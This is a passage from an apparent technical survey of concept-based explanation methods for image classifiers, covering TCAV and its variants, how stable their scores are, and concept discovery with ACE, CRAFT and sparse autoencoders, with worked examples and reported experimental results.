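The medical test used a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from level 0 (none) to level 4. Doctors base the grade on visible signs such as microaneurysms and laser scars. For level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for one they don't. For level 1, however, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2. Kim and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to grade level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted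 said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1.

A positive sensitivity means that the sign raises the logit for level 1. By itself, this makes level 1 more likely, so it doesn't explain why the model predicts level 2. The sign could explain the error if it raised the level 2 logit even more. To check this, one could apply TCAV to the difference between the two logits on the misgraded images, as one would to find out why a classifier prefers "husky" to "Shih Tzu".

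### Captions written into the pictures

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the approximate answer. They wrote a caption at the bottom of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. A network could learn to classify these pictures from the image, the caption or both.

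The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it had learned to use the image or the caption. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had used the image. For each class, they then built one CAV from the images and another from the captions. In the caption pictures, they shuffled all the other pixels so that only the caption was recognisable.

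For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, the networks sometimes relied on the caption and sometimes on the image. As noise made the captions less useful, accuracy without them rose, as expected, and so did the TCAV score for the image.

The researchers then tested whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw maps from one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise. The maps came from two gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and each participant did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, they looked at four images with their maps, rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their confidence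 on a 5-point scale.

The maps led participants to the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference in importance between the image and the caption or thought the wrong one mattered more. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever the maps from one of the two methods led participants to the right answer, the maps from the other did not.

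This is good evidence that people can't reliably read the relative importance of two cues from such maps. It fits the later watermark experiments, in which gradient maps highlighted a conspicuous mark whether or not the network relied on it. But the participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't compare how well people understand the two kinds of explanation. It also didn't include perturbation maps.

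The approximate answer is also incomplete. High accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify from the image alone, but it might still respond strongly to a caption when there is one, like the classifier that accepts either a mane or a tag. Putting the caption "zebra" on an image of a cab would test this. If the prediction changed to zebra, the caption would matter more than the accuracy without captions suggests.

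### Difference of means

A linear classifier chooses weights that separate the two sets of pictures, and these weights can point in a different direction from the change that the concept produces in the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to distractors, which are signals in the activations unrelated to the concept. The two-feature example of a suppressor variable applies here too. Let a layer's activations be $a_1 = s + \eta$ and $a_2 = \eta$, where $s$ is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for others, and $\eta$ is the lighting. The classifier subtracts the lighting, so its weights are (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only $a_1$, so the direction of the concept is (1, 0).

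The difference can reverse the result. If the zebra logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, its gradient is (1, 2) for every image. Along (1, 0), the sensitivity is 1, and adding stripes raises the logit. Along the classifier's direction, scaled to length one, the sensitivity is (1 − 2)/√2, or about −0.71. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second.

Pahde and colleagues therefore propose PatternCAV, which for pictures that either have the concept or don't is just the difference between the two average activations:

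$$v \propto \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{other}}.$$

Lighting cancels out of the difference of means if it is the same on average in both sets, but if the striped pictures are brighter, the difference also includes brightness.

They tested this on FunnyBirds, the program that renders cartoon birds. They defined each of ten classes by one part and randomised the other parts, so a network could only identify the class by using the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should then be far from 0.5. With PatternCAV, the scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible, while CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier gave scores closer to 0.5. For ResNet18, all the methods did equally well. A score of 0, which has the wrong sign, would also count as a good result by this measure, but maps of the sensitivities for individual parts supported the PatternCAV results.

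Another test measured how well each CAV matched the true direction of a concept, such as a timestamp inserted into pictures of skin lesions. PatternCAV matched it better than classifier CAVs did in every convolutional layer of VGG16. The test somewhat favours PatternCAV, because the true direction was the difference between the activations of the same picture with and without the timestamp, and the average of such differences is, like PatternCAV, a difference of means. Classifier CAVs were better at detecting whether a picture contained the concept, and Pahde and colleagues still recommend them for that purpose.

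Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, were mainly concerned with speed. FastCAV takes the average activation of the concept pictures and subtracts the average of all the pictures, concept and random together. If there are $n_c$ concept pictures and $n_r$ random ones, this gives

$$\mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\,\big(\mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{random}}\big).$$

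The fraction changes only the vector's length, so after scaling, FastCAV and PatternCAV are the same vector and give the same TCAV scores. For example, suppose the striped pictures average (4, 5) and an equal number of random pictures average (1, 1). Before scaling, PatternCAV is (3, 4) and FastCAV is (1.5, 2). Both become (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1.

On networks trained on ImageNet, FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than a support vector machine, the original TCAV program's default linear classifier. For a ResNet50, the average time per CAV fell from 135 seconds to about one. The accuracies of the two methods differed by at most 0.03. When Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated a TCAV analysis of GoogLeNet, "polka-dotted" and "striped" came out as more important for ladybirds than "zigzagged" with both methods. They suspect that the stripes come from blades of grass in the photographs.

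The two methods' CAVs had an average cosine similarity of between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. That is high for vectors with hundreds of thousands of numbers, but a similarity of 0.84 still corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. An angle of that size is enough to change the sign of the sensitivity for many images if their gradients are nearly perpendicular to the CAV. The two methods may therefore give similar results for the main concepts but different results for weaker ones, which would fit the differences that Pahde and colleagues found.

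The speed makes larger studies possible. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for textures after every epoch (one pass through the training data) while a ResNet50 learned ImageNet. The CAVs became more accurate as the network did. "Wave" ranked first among the textures in the first of the network's four blocks of layers but 32nd in the last. These rankings show where the network encodes a texture but don't show whether its predictions depend on it.

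### Regions in place of directions

A single direction can't represent every concept that a network distinguishes. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) give the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose a layer places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The four classes are easy to tell apart, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference between the two groups' means doesn't give a direction either, because both means are (0, 0).

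Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the linear classifier with one that can draw curved boundaries, so the concept becomes a region of the activation space, possibly in several pieces. A region has no single direction, so there is no directional derivative to compute. Their TCAR score is instead the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region $R$:

$$\text{TCAR} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_c : a(x) \in R\}\big|}{|X_c|}.$$

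"Concept Activation Regions" tested TCAR and TCAV on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species, all with human annotations of the concepts. It compared each method's scores with the true share of a class's examples that showed the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on the birds, and 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on the digits. TCAV also associated yellow wings with American crows, which are black.

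These results show that the regions detect concepts well, but not that TCAR is better at finding out what a model uses, because the score doesn't involve the class logit. Replacing the weights in every layer after the chosen one with random values would leave the TCAR scores unchanged. If nearly all the camels in a dataset stand on sand, and the layer encodes sand, "sand" will have a TCAR score near 1 for "camel" even if the classifier ignores it. TCAV measures whether more sand would raise the camel logit, so its scores need not match how often sand appears.

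## How far can a TCAV score be trusted?

The score of 0.75 for the four zebras came from a single CAV, (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the user draws a new batch of random pictures, retrains the concept classifier and gets (0.3, 0.95). The new direction is only about 19 degrees from the old one, but the TCAV score falls to 0.50.

| Image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity, first CAV | Sensitivity, second CAV |
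|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The second image accounts for the whole drop. It had a sensitivity close to zero, so a small turn of the CAV changed the sensitivity's sign, and TCAV counts only signs. The score fell to 0.50, the average for a meaningless direction, even though the network, the zebra images and the stripe images all stayed the same.

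### More random pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau measured how much a CAV varies between draws by adding up the variances of its numbers. They proved that, under mild assumptions, this total falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with this, whether the CAV came from a trained classifier or from the difference of means. The theorem treats the concept pictures as fixed, so it covers only the variation from the random ones.

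Each image's sensitivity settles at the same rate as the CAV, but the TCAV score often doesn't. In most of the experiments its variance soon levelled off. To see why, suppose an image's estimated sensitivity $S$ is normally distributed around its true value $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2/N$. The image counts as positive with probability

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

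where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. If $\mu = 0$, the probability is one half for every $N$, and the image's vote remains a coin flip. Few images will have a true sensitivity of exactly zero, but those with a small one behave similarly at the usual sample sizes. If $\mu$ is a twentieth of $\sigma$, raising $N$ from 10 to 300 divides the variance of the sensitivity by 30 but lowers the variance of the vote only from 0.25 to 0.16.

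Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend the difference of means and as many random pictures as possible for anyone who needs a stable CAV, for example to steer a network by adding it to the activations. For a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of pictures each, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

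### Graded votes

Schnoor and colleagues change the score itself. Their α-TCAV replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1 and averages these over the images of the class:

$$\text{TCAV}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|X_c|}\sum_{x \in X_c} \Phi\big(\alpha\, S_c(x)\big).$$

A sensitivity far above zero counts as nearly 1, one far below zero as nearly 0, and one near zero as about 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the four zebras contribute 0.73, 0.56, 0.33 and 0.79 under the first CAV, and 0.62, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.83 under the second. Both sets average 0.60. The averages agree this closely partly by luck, because the changes in the other images happen to cancel, but the contribution of the image that changed sign now shifts by only 0.08 instead of 1.

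A fixed $\alpha$ of 1 is suitable only for illustration, because if every sensitivity in a layer were a thousand times smaller, every concept would score about 0.50. Schnoor and colleagues instead divide each sensitivity $S$ by its standard error $\tau$ (how much it would vary between re-estimated CAVs) and use $\Phi(\kappa S/\tau)$. With $\kappa = 1$ and no prior preference for either sign, the graded vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive. The second zebra's sensitivity of 0.14 would contribute 0.92 if its standard error were 0.1, but 0.69 if it were 0.28.

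They advise against splitting a fixed supply of pictures over many CAVs, which conflicts with Wenkmann and Garreau's advice. Under the normal model, whether splitting helps depends on the image. For an image with $\mu = 0.2\sigma$, one CAV trained on 100 pictures gives the right sign 98% of the time. Five CAVs trained on 20 pictures each are right only 81% of the time, so their average vote is closer to one half, and its variance is higher (0.030 compared with 0.022). For an image with $\mu = 0$, however, splitting reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05. The α-TCAV setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as $s$ separate CAVs with no larger variance under the model, and needs only one CAV. If pictures are plentiful, the conflict largely disappears, because each additional CAV can have a full-sized batch of its own.

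Schnoor and colleagues tested this on bird photographs, using ten attributes and ten classes and redrawing the CAV 250 times per setting. The version matched to five CAVs had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest. All the variances fell as the number of pictures grew, though generally more slowly than $1/N$, so the variance doesn't always level off. Graded votes hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so their main benefit is a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty.

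The same experiment exposed an error that smoothing can't remove. The researchers built one reference CAV by comparing all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it, and another by making that comparison within each species and averaging over species. The share of positive sensitivities could differ considerably between the two. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so the first CAV may partly represent the species, however precisely it is estimated.

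### Different layers

Nicolson and colleagues examined three such errors by trying to reject three hypotheses: that a concept's CAVs are consistent across layers, that a CAV represents only the concept it is named after, and that a CAV cannot depend on where the concept appears in the picture. Besides photographs, they used *Elements*, a synthetic dataset whose pictures each contain several simple shapes. They control every shape's colour, texture, size and position and define the classes, so they know which concepts an accurate network has to use.

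Let $f$ be the part of the network between two layers. The CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ are consistent if adding $v_1$ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding $v_2$ in the later one:

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a.$$

A single ReLU unit shows why this usually fails. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises its output by 1, while adding 1 to an input of −3 changes nothing, so no single $v_2$ fits both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if $f$ is linear apart from a part that repeats periodically along $v_1$, which is unlikely in a trained network. In a ResNet-50, they found an error even when they optimised $v_2$ to match. The error was larger for the ordinary "striped" CAVs and largest for random CAVs.

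As a result, TCAV scores from different layers can contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares" in *Elements*, "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In the ResNet-50, only the TCAV scores from a late layer indicated that stripes raise the class scores for "tiger" and "leopard".

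To find out how common this is, they counted the layers in which a significant score was above the average for random CAVs. Their consistency measure is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for *Elements* and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. Even splits were rare, but at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest in 23% of cases for *Elements* and 14% for ImageNet.

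Two layers can give conflicting TCAV scores without either score being wrong, because an early layer may encode stripes as a local texture and a later one may encode them as part of an animal's coat. But a user who tests only one layer can't know whether another would reverse the conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues recommend using CAVs for several layers.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV is entangled if it also responds to a related concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on versions of *Elements* with different links between "red" and "triangle". When all combinations were equally common, the two CAVs had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the CAVs were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. The CAVs of concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarity,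 so the CAV for "red" also partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

In the version of the dataset where only triangles were red, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of the class definition. The network found all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red, and attribute the score to the entangled CAV. The accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red, but red could still raise the class's logit, because every red shape in that dataset is a triangle. Rendering a striped square in red and in blue and comparing the logits could settle this.

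They recommend computing the cosine similarities between the CAVs of related concepts and comparing them with what one would expect. If the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" are highly similar, a score for either concept may partly reflect the other.

### Where the concept appears

In a convolutional network, a CAV has one number for every channel at every position of the activation grid. The numbers at each position form a vector, and its length, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm, shows how much that position can contribute to the sensitivity. If the example pictures show stripes only on the left, the norms are large on the left and near zero on the right. The CAV then represents "stripes on the left", and the right half of the image has little effect on the TCAV score.

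Drawing these norms as a grid reveals a CAV's dependence on position, and randomly flipping the example pictures can reduce it. One can also use position-dependent CAVs to test whether a network treats a concept the same way everywhere in the image. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes or triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of CAVs for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs.

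### Several concepts at once

TCAV tests each concept separately, so correlated concepts can all appear important when the network uses only one. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) measures concepts jointly. For images whose concepts and outcome, such as a diagnosis, are known, it calculates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

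The program uses partial least squares to find a weighted combination of concepts and a direction in the activations that vary together as strongly as possible. It then subtracts this pattern from both the concepts and the activations and repeats the search on what is left. For each pattern, it adds the concepts to a regression one at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest, and credits each with the extra variance it explains. The shares of all the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

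Suppose an activation is the single number $h = 2a + b$, where the concepts $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of $h$ is 7. By itself, $a$ explains 89% of it and $b$ explains 57%, for a total of 146%. ICON enters $a$ first and assigns it 89%, leaving 11% for $b$. If the activation were $h = a$, then $b$ would still explain 25% by itself, but ICON would assign it 0%, avoiding a false alarm. However, giving the shared variance to the stronger concept is a convention, and in the first case it makes $b$ look less important than its coefficient suggests.

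In simulated images with 100 concepts, 85 of them irrelevant to the images, ICON assigned 34% and 22% of the importance to the wrong concepts in the two layers before the output, compared with 52% and 39% for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON. The comparison with CAVs is a little unfair because the researchers defined true importance as a share of variance, which TCAV doesn't measure.

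Rane and colleagues also inserted a microscope lens into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer. As the proportion of melanoma training pictures containing the lens increased from 0 to 90%, the lens's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0 to 43%. They then audited a network that had never seen a lens, using test sets where the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated. The lens's ICON share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the CAV-based scores remained high, which would have wrongly suggested that the network had learned a shortcut. The correct share need not be exactly zero, since a watermark affected even the network trained on unmarked cats and dogs, which had never seen it.

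They also applied ICON to a network that distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the network was retrained on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance, which supports ICON's attribution. For another network, which predicted age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to true age, left about 22% unexplained, and found no substantial shortcut.

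That remainder could come from a concept missing from the list or from one that the network encodes non-linearly, and ICON can't distinguish the two. ICON also measures variance, so a large share in an early layer shows only that the layer encodes the concept. The early layers of the clean network also encoded the microscope lens. The outcome and the concepts compete for shared variance, so if a shortcut closely follows the diagnosis, ICON could attribute the shortcut's share to the diagnosis. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspected shortcut with a separate test, as they did by retraining.

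### The choice of example pictures

Changing the pictures that define a concept can change its CAV far more than another random draw does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs in one scene classifier for the same 32 concepts from two annotated collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1, which is close to a right angle. For "bag" it was 0.006, about the same as for two unrelated directions.

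One likely reason that CAVs from Pascal and ADE20k differ is that the two collections show concepts in different contexts. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Some of the difference may also be sampling error, which one could measure by comparing CAVs from two halves of the same collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures that resemble the model's training data.

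The choice of pictures without the concept, called the negative set, also affects the results. Nicolson and colleagues tested this on a melanoma classifier. With random skin pictures as the negative set, CAVs for medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures in which doctors had marked the sign as absent. But the CAVs for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which have opposite meanings, then resembled each other more than they resembled the CAVs for other concepts, probably because they shared a negative set. The TCAV scores still looked convincing, since many were consistent across layers and they were high for the irregular signs that doctors associate with melanoma. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support meaningful scores.

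Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a network can be using a concept that is harder to learn than the class it supposedly explains. One method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all harder to detect than the bathroom. This suggests that the network may not use those concepts but doesn't prove it, because the researchers detected the concepts with a linear model on fixed features, while the scene classifier had been trained in full for its own task. A network could also combine weak, unreliable evidence of a toilet with many other clues.

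Long lists of concepts also cause trouble for readers. In a study of 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had to check eight, 61% when checking 16 and 57% when checking 32. The median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a limit of 32. Recognition was already falling below that limit, so it reflects preference more than a sudden loss of ability. The study's explanations were weighted sums of concepts, so the limit is only a rough guide for a table of TCAV scores.

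### Is a concept one direction?

TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in a layer's activations. A CAV's high accuracy on held-out pictures supports only the weaker claim that a flat boundary can separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The CAVs for "striped" in the ResNet-50 have over 96% accuracy in every layer tested. But one can interpret the TCAV score as the effect of adding stripes only if stripes also move the activations in roughly the CAV's direction, whatever else the picture shows.

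Some practical evidence supports this stronger claim. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work that adds concept vectors to a language model's activations and changes its text in the intended way. But the layer results count against the claim as a general rule, because even if stripes caused the same shift in every picture at one layer, the non-linear layers above would usually make that shift differ between pictures. The assumption can therefore hold only approximately, and better in some layers than in others.

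The low accuracies for medical signs are harder to interpret. The network may not encode those signs, it may encode them along a curve or in several separate regions, or the examples may be poor. Training a classifier with a curved boundary on the same activations, as in concept activation regions, helps to distinguish these cases. If it does much better than the linear classifier on new pictures, a single direction is missing part of the concept. If both fail, we can't tell whether the network doesn't encode the sign or the examples are poor. Learned feature sets, which find directions without named examples, usually also assume that concepts are encoded linearly.

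### What to report with a score

CAV explanations can also be manipulated deliberately, so readers need enough detail to repeat the analysis. In the zebra example, researchers should publish the striped and negative pictures, or at least say where they came from and how many there were. They should also name the layer, explain how they computed the CAV, and report its held-out accuracy. If the CAV can't distinguish striped pictures from the negative ones, its score doesn't measure how stripes affect the model's predictions.

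A report of a TCAV score should include its spread over repeated draws, the scores of random CAVs, and the results for other layers, including any that conflict with it. A user who tested forty concepts should list all forty, not just the significant ones. Similarities with related concepts, such as "grass" or "zigzagged", show whether one of them might explain the score, and a grid of spatial norms shows whether the CAV covers the whole image. If the conclusion matters, the report should also include a test on the images themselves, such as the change in the zebra logit after an editor replaces the stripes with a plain coat.

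## Can concepts be found without someone naming them first?

TCAV scores only the concepts that a user thinks of and collects pictures for. Someone studying basketball photographs might test "ball" and "hoop" but never think of the players' shirts, and the two scores wouldn't reveal the omission. Concept discovery instead starts with a program that looks for recurring patterns in the network's activations, and a person then tries to find out what those patterns are.

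### Clustering pieces of photographs

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which explains one class at a time. In experiments on the Inception-V3 network, ACE took 50 photographs of a class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. The pieces ranged from patches of texture to whole objects. ACE enlarged every piece to the network's input size, filled the empty space with grey, and recorded the activation in a late layer.

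Next, the program grouped the pieces into 25 clusters using k-means, which assigns each piece's activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The program kept the 40 pieces nearest to each centre and dropped clusters that came from only one or a few photographs. TCAV then scored each remaining cluster, using its pieces as the concept pictures.

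For the class "basketball", the cluster showing players' jerseys scored highest, above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. They also pasted pieces from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, so its classification of those classes depended little on how the pieces were arranged.

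ACE inherits some problems from its parts. The grey filling can affect the activations, as it does in LIME. The clustering puts each piece in a single group, even if the piece shows both stripes and grass. The selection keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces from 50 photographs, so it may discard a rare but important cue. The method can also return near-duplicates, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. ACE is still in use, and Schmalwasser and colleagues found that their faster CAVs can replace the original ones in it.

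### Are the discovered concepts enough?

Ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most of a network's behaviour unexplained. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score to measure this. For each patch of an image, a program computes how closely the activation aligns with each concept vector and sets weak matches to zero. A small trained network rebuilds the layer's activations from these numbers alone, and the original network's remaining layers classify the result. The score compares the accuracy of this detour with the original accuracy, after subtracting chance from both:

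$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

If a network with ten classes is 90% accurate, and 70% accurate when its predictions go through the concepts, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues use a simple case to show why a set of concepts needs its own score. Suppose a model outputs 1 when an odd number of ten independent concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows which of nine concepts are present can still only guess the output, so the completeness of those nine is 0. The completeness of all ten is 1. TCAV may not detect that any of the concepts matter, because adding a concept raises the output in half of the cases and lowers it in the other half. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness among the concepts using Shapley values and call the result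 ConceptSHAP. When the concepts are added one at a time, only the last one increases the completeness. Each concept is last in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 0.1.

The score can also guide the search for concepts. The program adjusts the concept vectors to improve the classification, while keeping each vector close to a group of similar patches and far from the other vectors.

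Completeness compares accuracies, so it can hide disagreements. If the network and the detour are both 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different images, completeness is 1 even though they disagree on a fifth of the images.

### CRAFT and perturbation in concept space

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, let each piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. The program collects the images that the network assigned to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts random crops from them, which avoids grey filling, and records one activation per crop. These activations form the rows of a matrix $A$ without negative numbers. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices that are also non-negative:

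$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept's direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. For example, if "dirt" is (2, 0, 1) and "trousers" is (0, 1, 0), a crop with the activation (4, 3, 2) contains 2 units of dirt and 3 of trousers. Because no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative, one concept can't cancel another.

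When a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which may separate the parts.

To measure importance, the program multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and runs the remaining layers. This is perturbation again, moved from pixels to concepts. If $M_i$ is the random number for concept $i$, $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the others and $Y$ is the output, the importance is the total Sobol index

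$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if every other concept were held fixed. For an output of $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. They would be the same for $3M_1 - M_2$, so the index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output.

In a smooth version of the two-cue horse classifiers, the "both" model outputs $M_1M_2$ and the "either" model outputs $1-(1-M_1)(1-M_2)$. Each cue has an index of 4/7 in both models, so the index detects redundant cues, which occlusion misses, but can't show whether the cues replace or require each other. The problem of choosing a baseline also remains, because setting the coefficient for stripes to zero while leaving the rest of a zebra unchanged may produce an activation that no photograph would.

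Fel and colleagues removed or restored concepts in order of importance in a test on more than 100,000 images. The output changed faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. This is evidence that the Sobol index better predicts the effect of removing concepts, but the index has an advantage because the test uses the same kind of perturbation.

An example in the paper shows what the method can add to a heatmap. A network gave the label "shovel" to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon. The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear to shovel snow.

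### Sparse autoencoders

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe many discovery methods as an encoder, which turns an activation into concept coefficients, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. When the decoder is linear, the method learns a dictionary of directions $d_j$ and writes each activation as

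$$a \approx \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

The methods differ mainly in the coefficients they allow. In k-means clustering, one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. In CRAFT, any number of them can be positive. A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than the activation has numbers, but uses only a few for each activation. It does this by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big\lVert a_i - \textstyle\sum_j z_{ij} d_j \big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_{ij}|\Big].$$

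The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second favours small coefficients, many of them zero. Some versions instead keep only the $k$ largest coefficients. The encoder is a small network that computes the coefficients in one pass, which avoids solving a new optimisation problem for every activation.

This objective can be lower when one direction represents a mixture of concepts than when each concept has its own direction. Suppose stripes are the direction (1, 0) and grass is (0, 1), and a photograph of a zebra on grass has the activation (3, 4). The two separate directions reconstruct it with coefficients of 3 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of $7\lambda$. A single "striped grass" direction, (0.6, 0.8), reconstructs it just as well with a coefficient of 5 and a penalty of $5\lambda$. If zebras nearly always appear with grass in similar proportions, training may produce the mixed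 direction instead of the two separate ones.

### Patches and their neighbours

When applied to a vision transformer, the autoencoder usually processes each patch's activation separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the objective, so it implicitly treats neighbouring patches as independent. In real images they aren't, because a lawn or a ceiling covers many patches. As a result, one direction may cover only scattered parts of the lawn, while other directions cover the rest.

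Their Spatial-SAE writes each patch's coefficients as the sum of a smooth part $s_i$, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. It adds a penalty on the smooth part,

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2,$$

along with one that encourages the local part to differ between neighbours. Consider four grassy patches in a row. If one "grass" direction has a coefficient of 1 in all four, this penalty is zero. If two directions take turns, the ordinary sparsity penalty is the same as before, but both coefficients change at each of the three borders, which costs $3\mu$.

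Mencattini and colleagues first tested this on synthetic activations with known concepts. Averaged over four types of autoencoder, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. It won every comparison for two of the types and about 86% for the weakest. The test suits the method because the data had smooth and local patterns, although they weren't drawn from the exact model behind the method. The number of wins also doesn't measure the size of the gain. Adding the spatial penalty to an otherwise identical version of the method improved the detection of active concepts by up to 6.9 percentage points.

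Mencattini and colleagues then used activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. For each annotated class, such as "grass", they found the direction that detected it best. They divided that direction's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, by that of a linear classifier trained for the class. With one type of autoencoder, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. The activations within a region also became more consistent, but reconstruction got worse, especially for fine spatial detail. They argue that concepts lie mostly outside this detail, but their annotations mark regions such as floors and paintings, and a concept such as "whisker" might be affected more.

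### Concepts that need several directions

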